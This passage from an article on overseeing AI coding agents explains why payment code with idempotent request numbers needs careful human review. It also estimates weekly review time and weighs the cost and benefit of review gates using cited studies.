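| Prices shown in other currencies | Yes | Yes, by comparing them with published rates | Delegate and test |
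| Receipts and sales charts | Yes | Yes | Delegate and test |

One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says much the same areas need strong human ownership: authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations. The team therefore adds that any change to how the database stores payments gets the same care, whichever part of the software it belongs to.

Code that charges cards shows what "know it well" means. Sometimes the bank charges a card but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the program has to try again. To prevent a second charge, the program sends the same request number each time, and the bank ignores a number it has already handled. Suppose an agent tidies this code and makes it create a new number for every attempt. All the tests pass because the simulated bank in the tests always replies, but the next time the connection drops after a real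 charge, the customer will be charged twice.

The two people responsible have to know why the number stays the same, but they don't have to remember every line. Before they accept a change to this code, one of them explains to the other what happens when the reply is lost, and they run that case. They also write down the reason and add a test. If the team later starts comparing its charges with the bank's records every hour, it will catch double charges much sooner, and this code will need less study.

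The team expects 30 changes a week and estimates that agents save an hour on each. Its estimates for studying them are:

| Changes | Number per week | Study time per change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three critical parts | 6 | 40 minutes for each of two people | 8 hours |
| The accountants' report | 9 | 20 minutes for one person | 3 hours |
| Everything else | 15 | 4 minutes for one person | 1 hour |

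The team spends 12 of the 30 hours it saved, for a net saving of 18 hours. If it gave all 30 changes the most careful treatment, it would spend 40 hours, 10 more than it saved, and would have done better to write some of the code by hand.

### Do these practices give back the time saved?

These practices use up some of the time AI saves. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the gate added about 16 minutes. The people coding by hand had spent 40 minutes longer than those with unrestricted AI and were less than half finished, so the gate used up at most two fifths of the time AI had saved.

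Those 16 minutes led to 38 more successful repairs per 100 people, or one for every 43 minutes spent on the gate. If every program later had one such fault that AI couldn't repair, the gate would be worthwhile as long as a failed repair did harm equivalent to more than 43 minutes of work. If only one program in ten had such a fault, the harm would have to exceed about seven hours of work, and at one in a hundred, about 71 hours. Better agents leave fewer of these faults, which weakens the case for gates on ordinary software. Charging customers twice could easily cost a company more than 71 hours of work, so a gate on the code that charges cards could still be worthwhile.

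This calculation assumes that the benefit lasts until the fault appears. The studies by Sankaranarayanan, Chou et al., White et al. and Nam et al. all tested people in the same session as the work, so they can't show whether a gate, a drawing or an explanation still helps three months later. The review by Tavantzis et al. reports practitioners' experience with small changes, handwritten interfaces, recorded reasons, rotation and walkthroughs, but no measured effect on understanding.

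A team could test one of these practices on its own code. For a month, it could toss a coin for each agent-written change and require an explanation only if it lands heads. Three months later, it could ask the developers who accepted the changes to predict what would happen if someone altered that code, then run the altered code to check their predictions.
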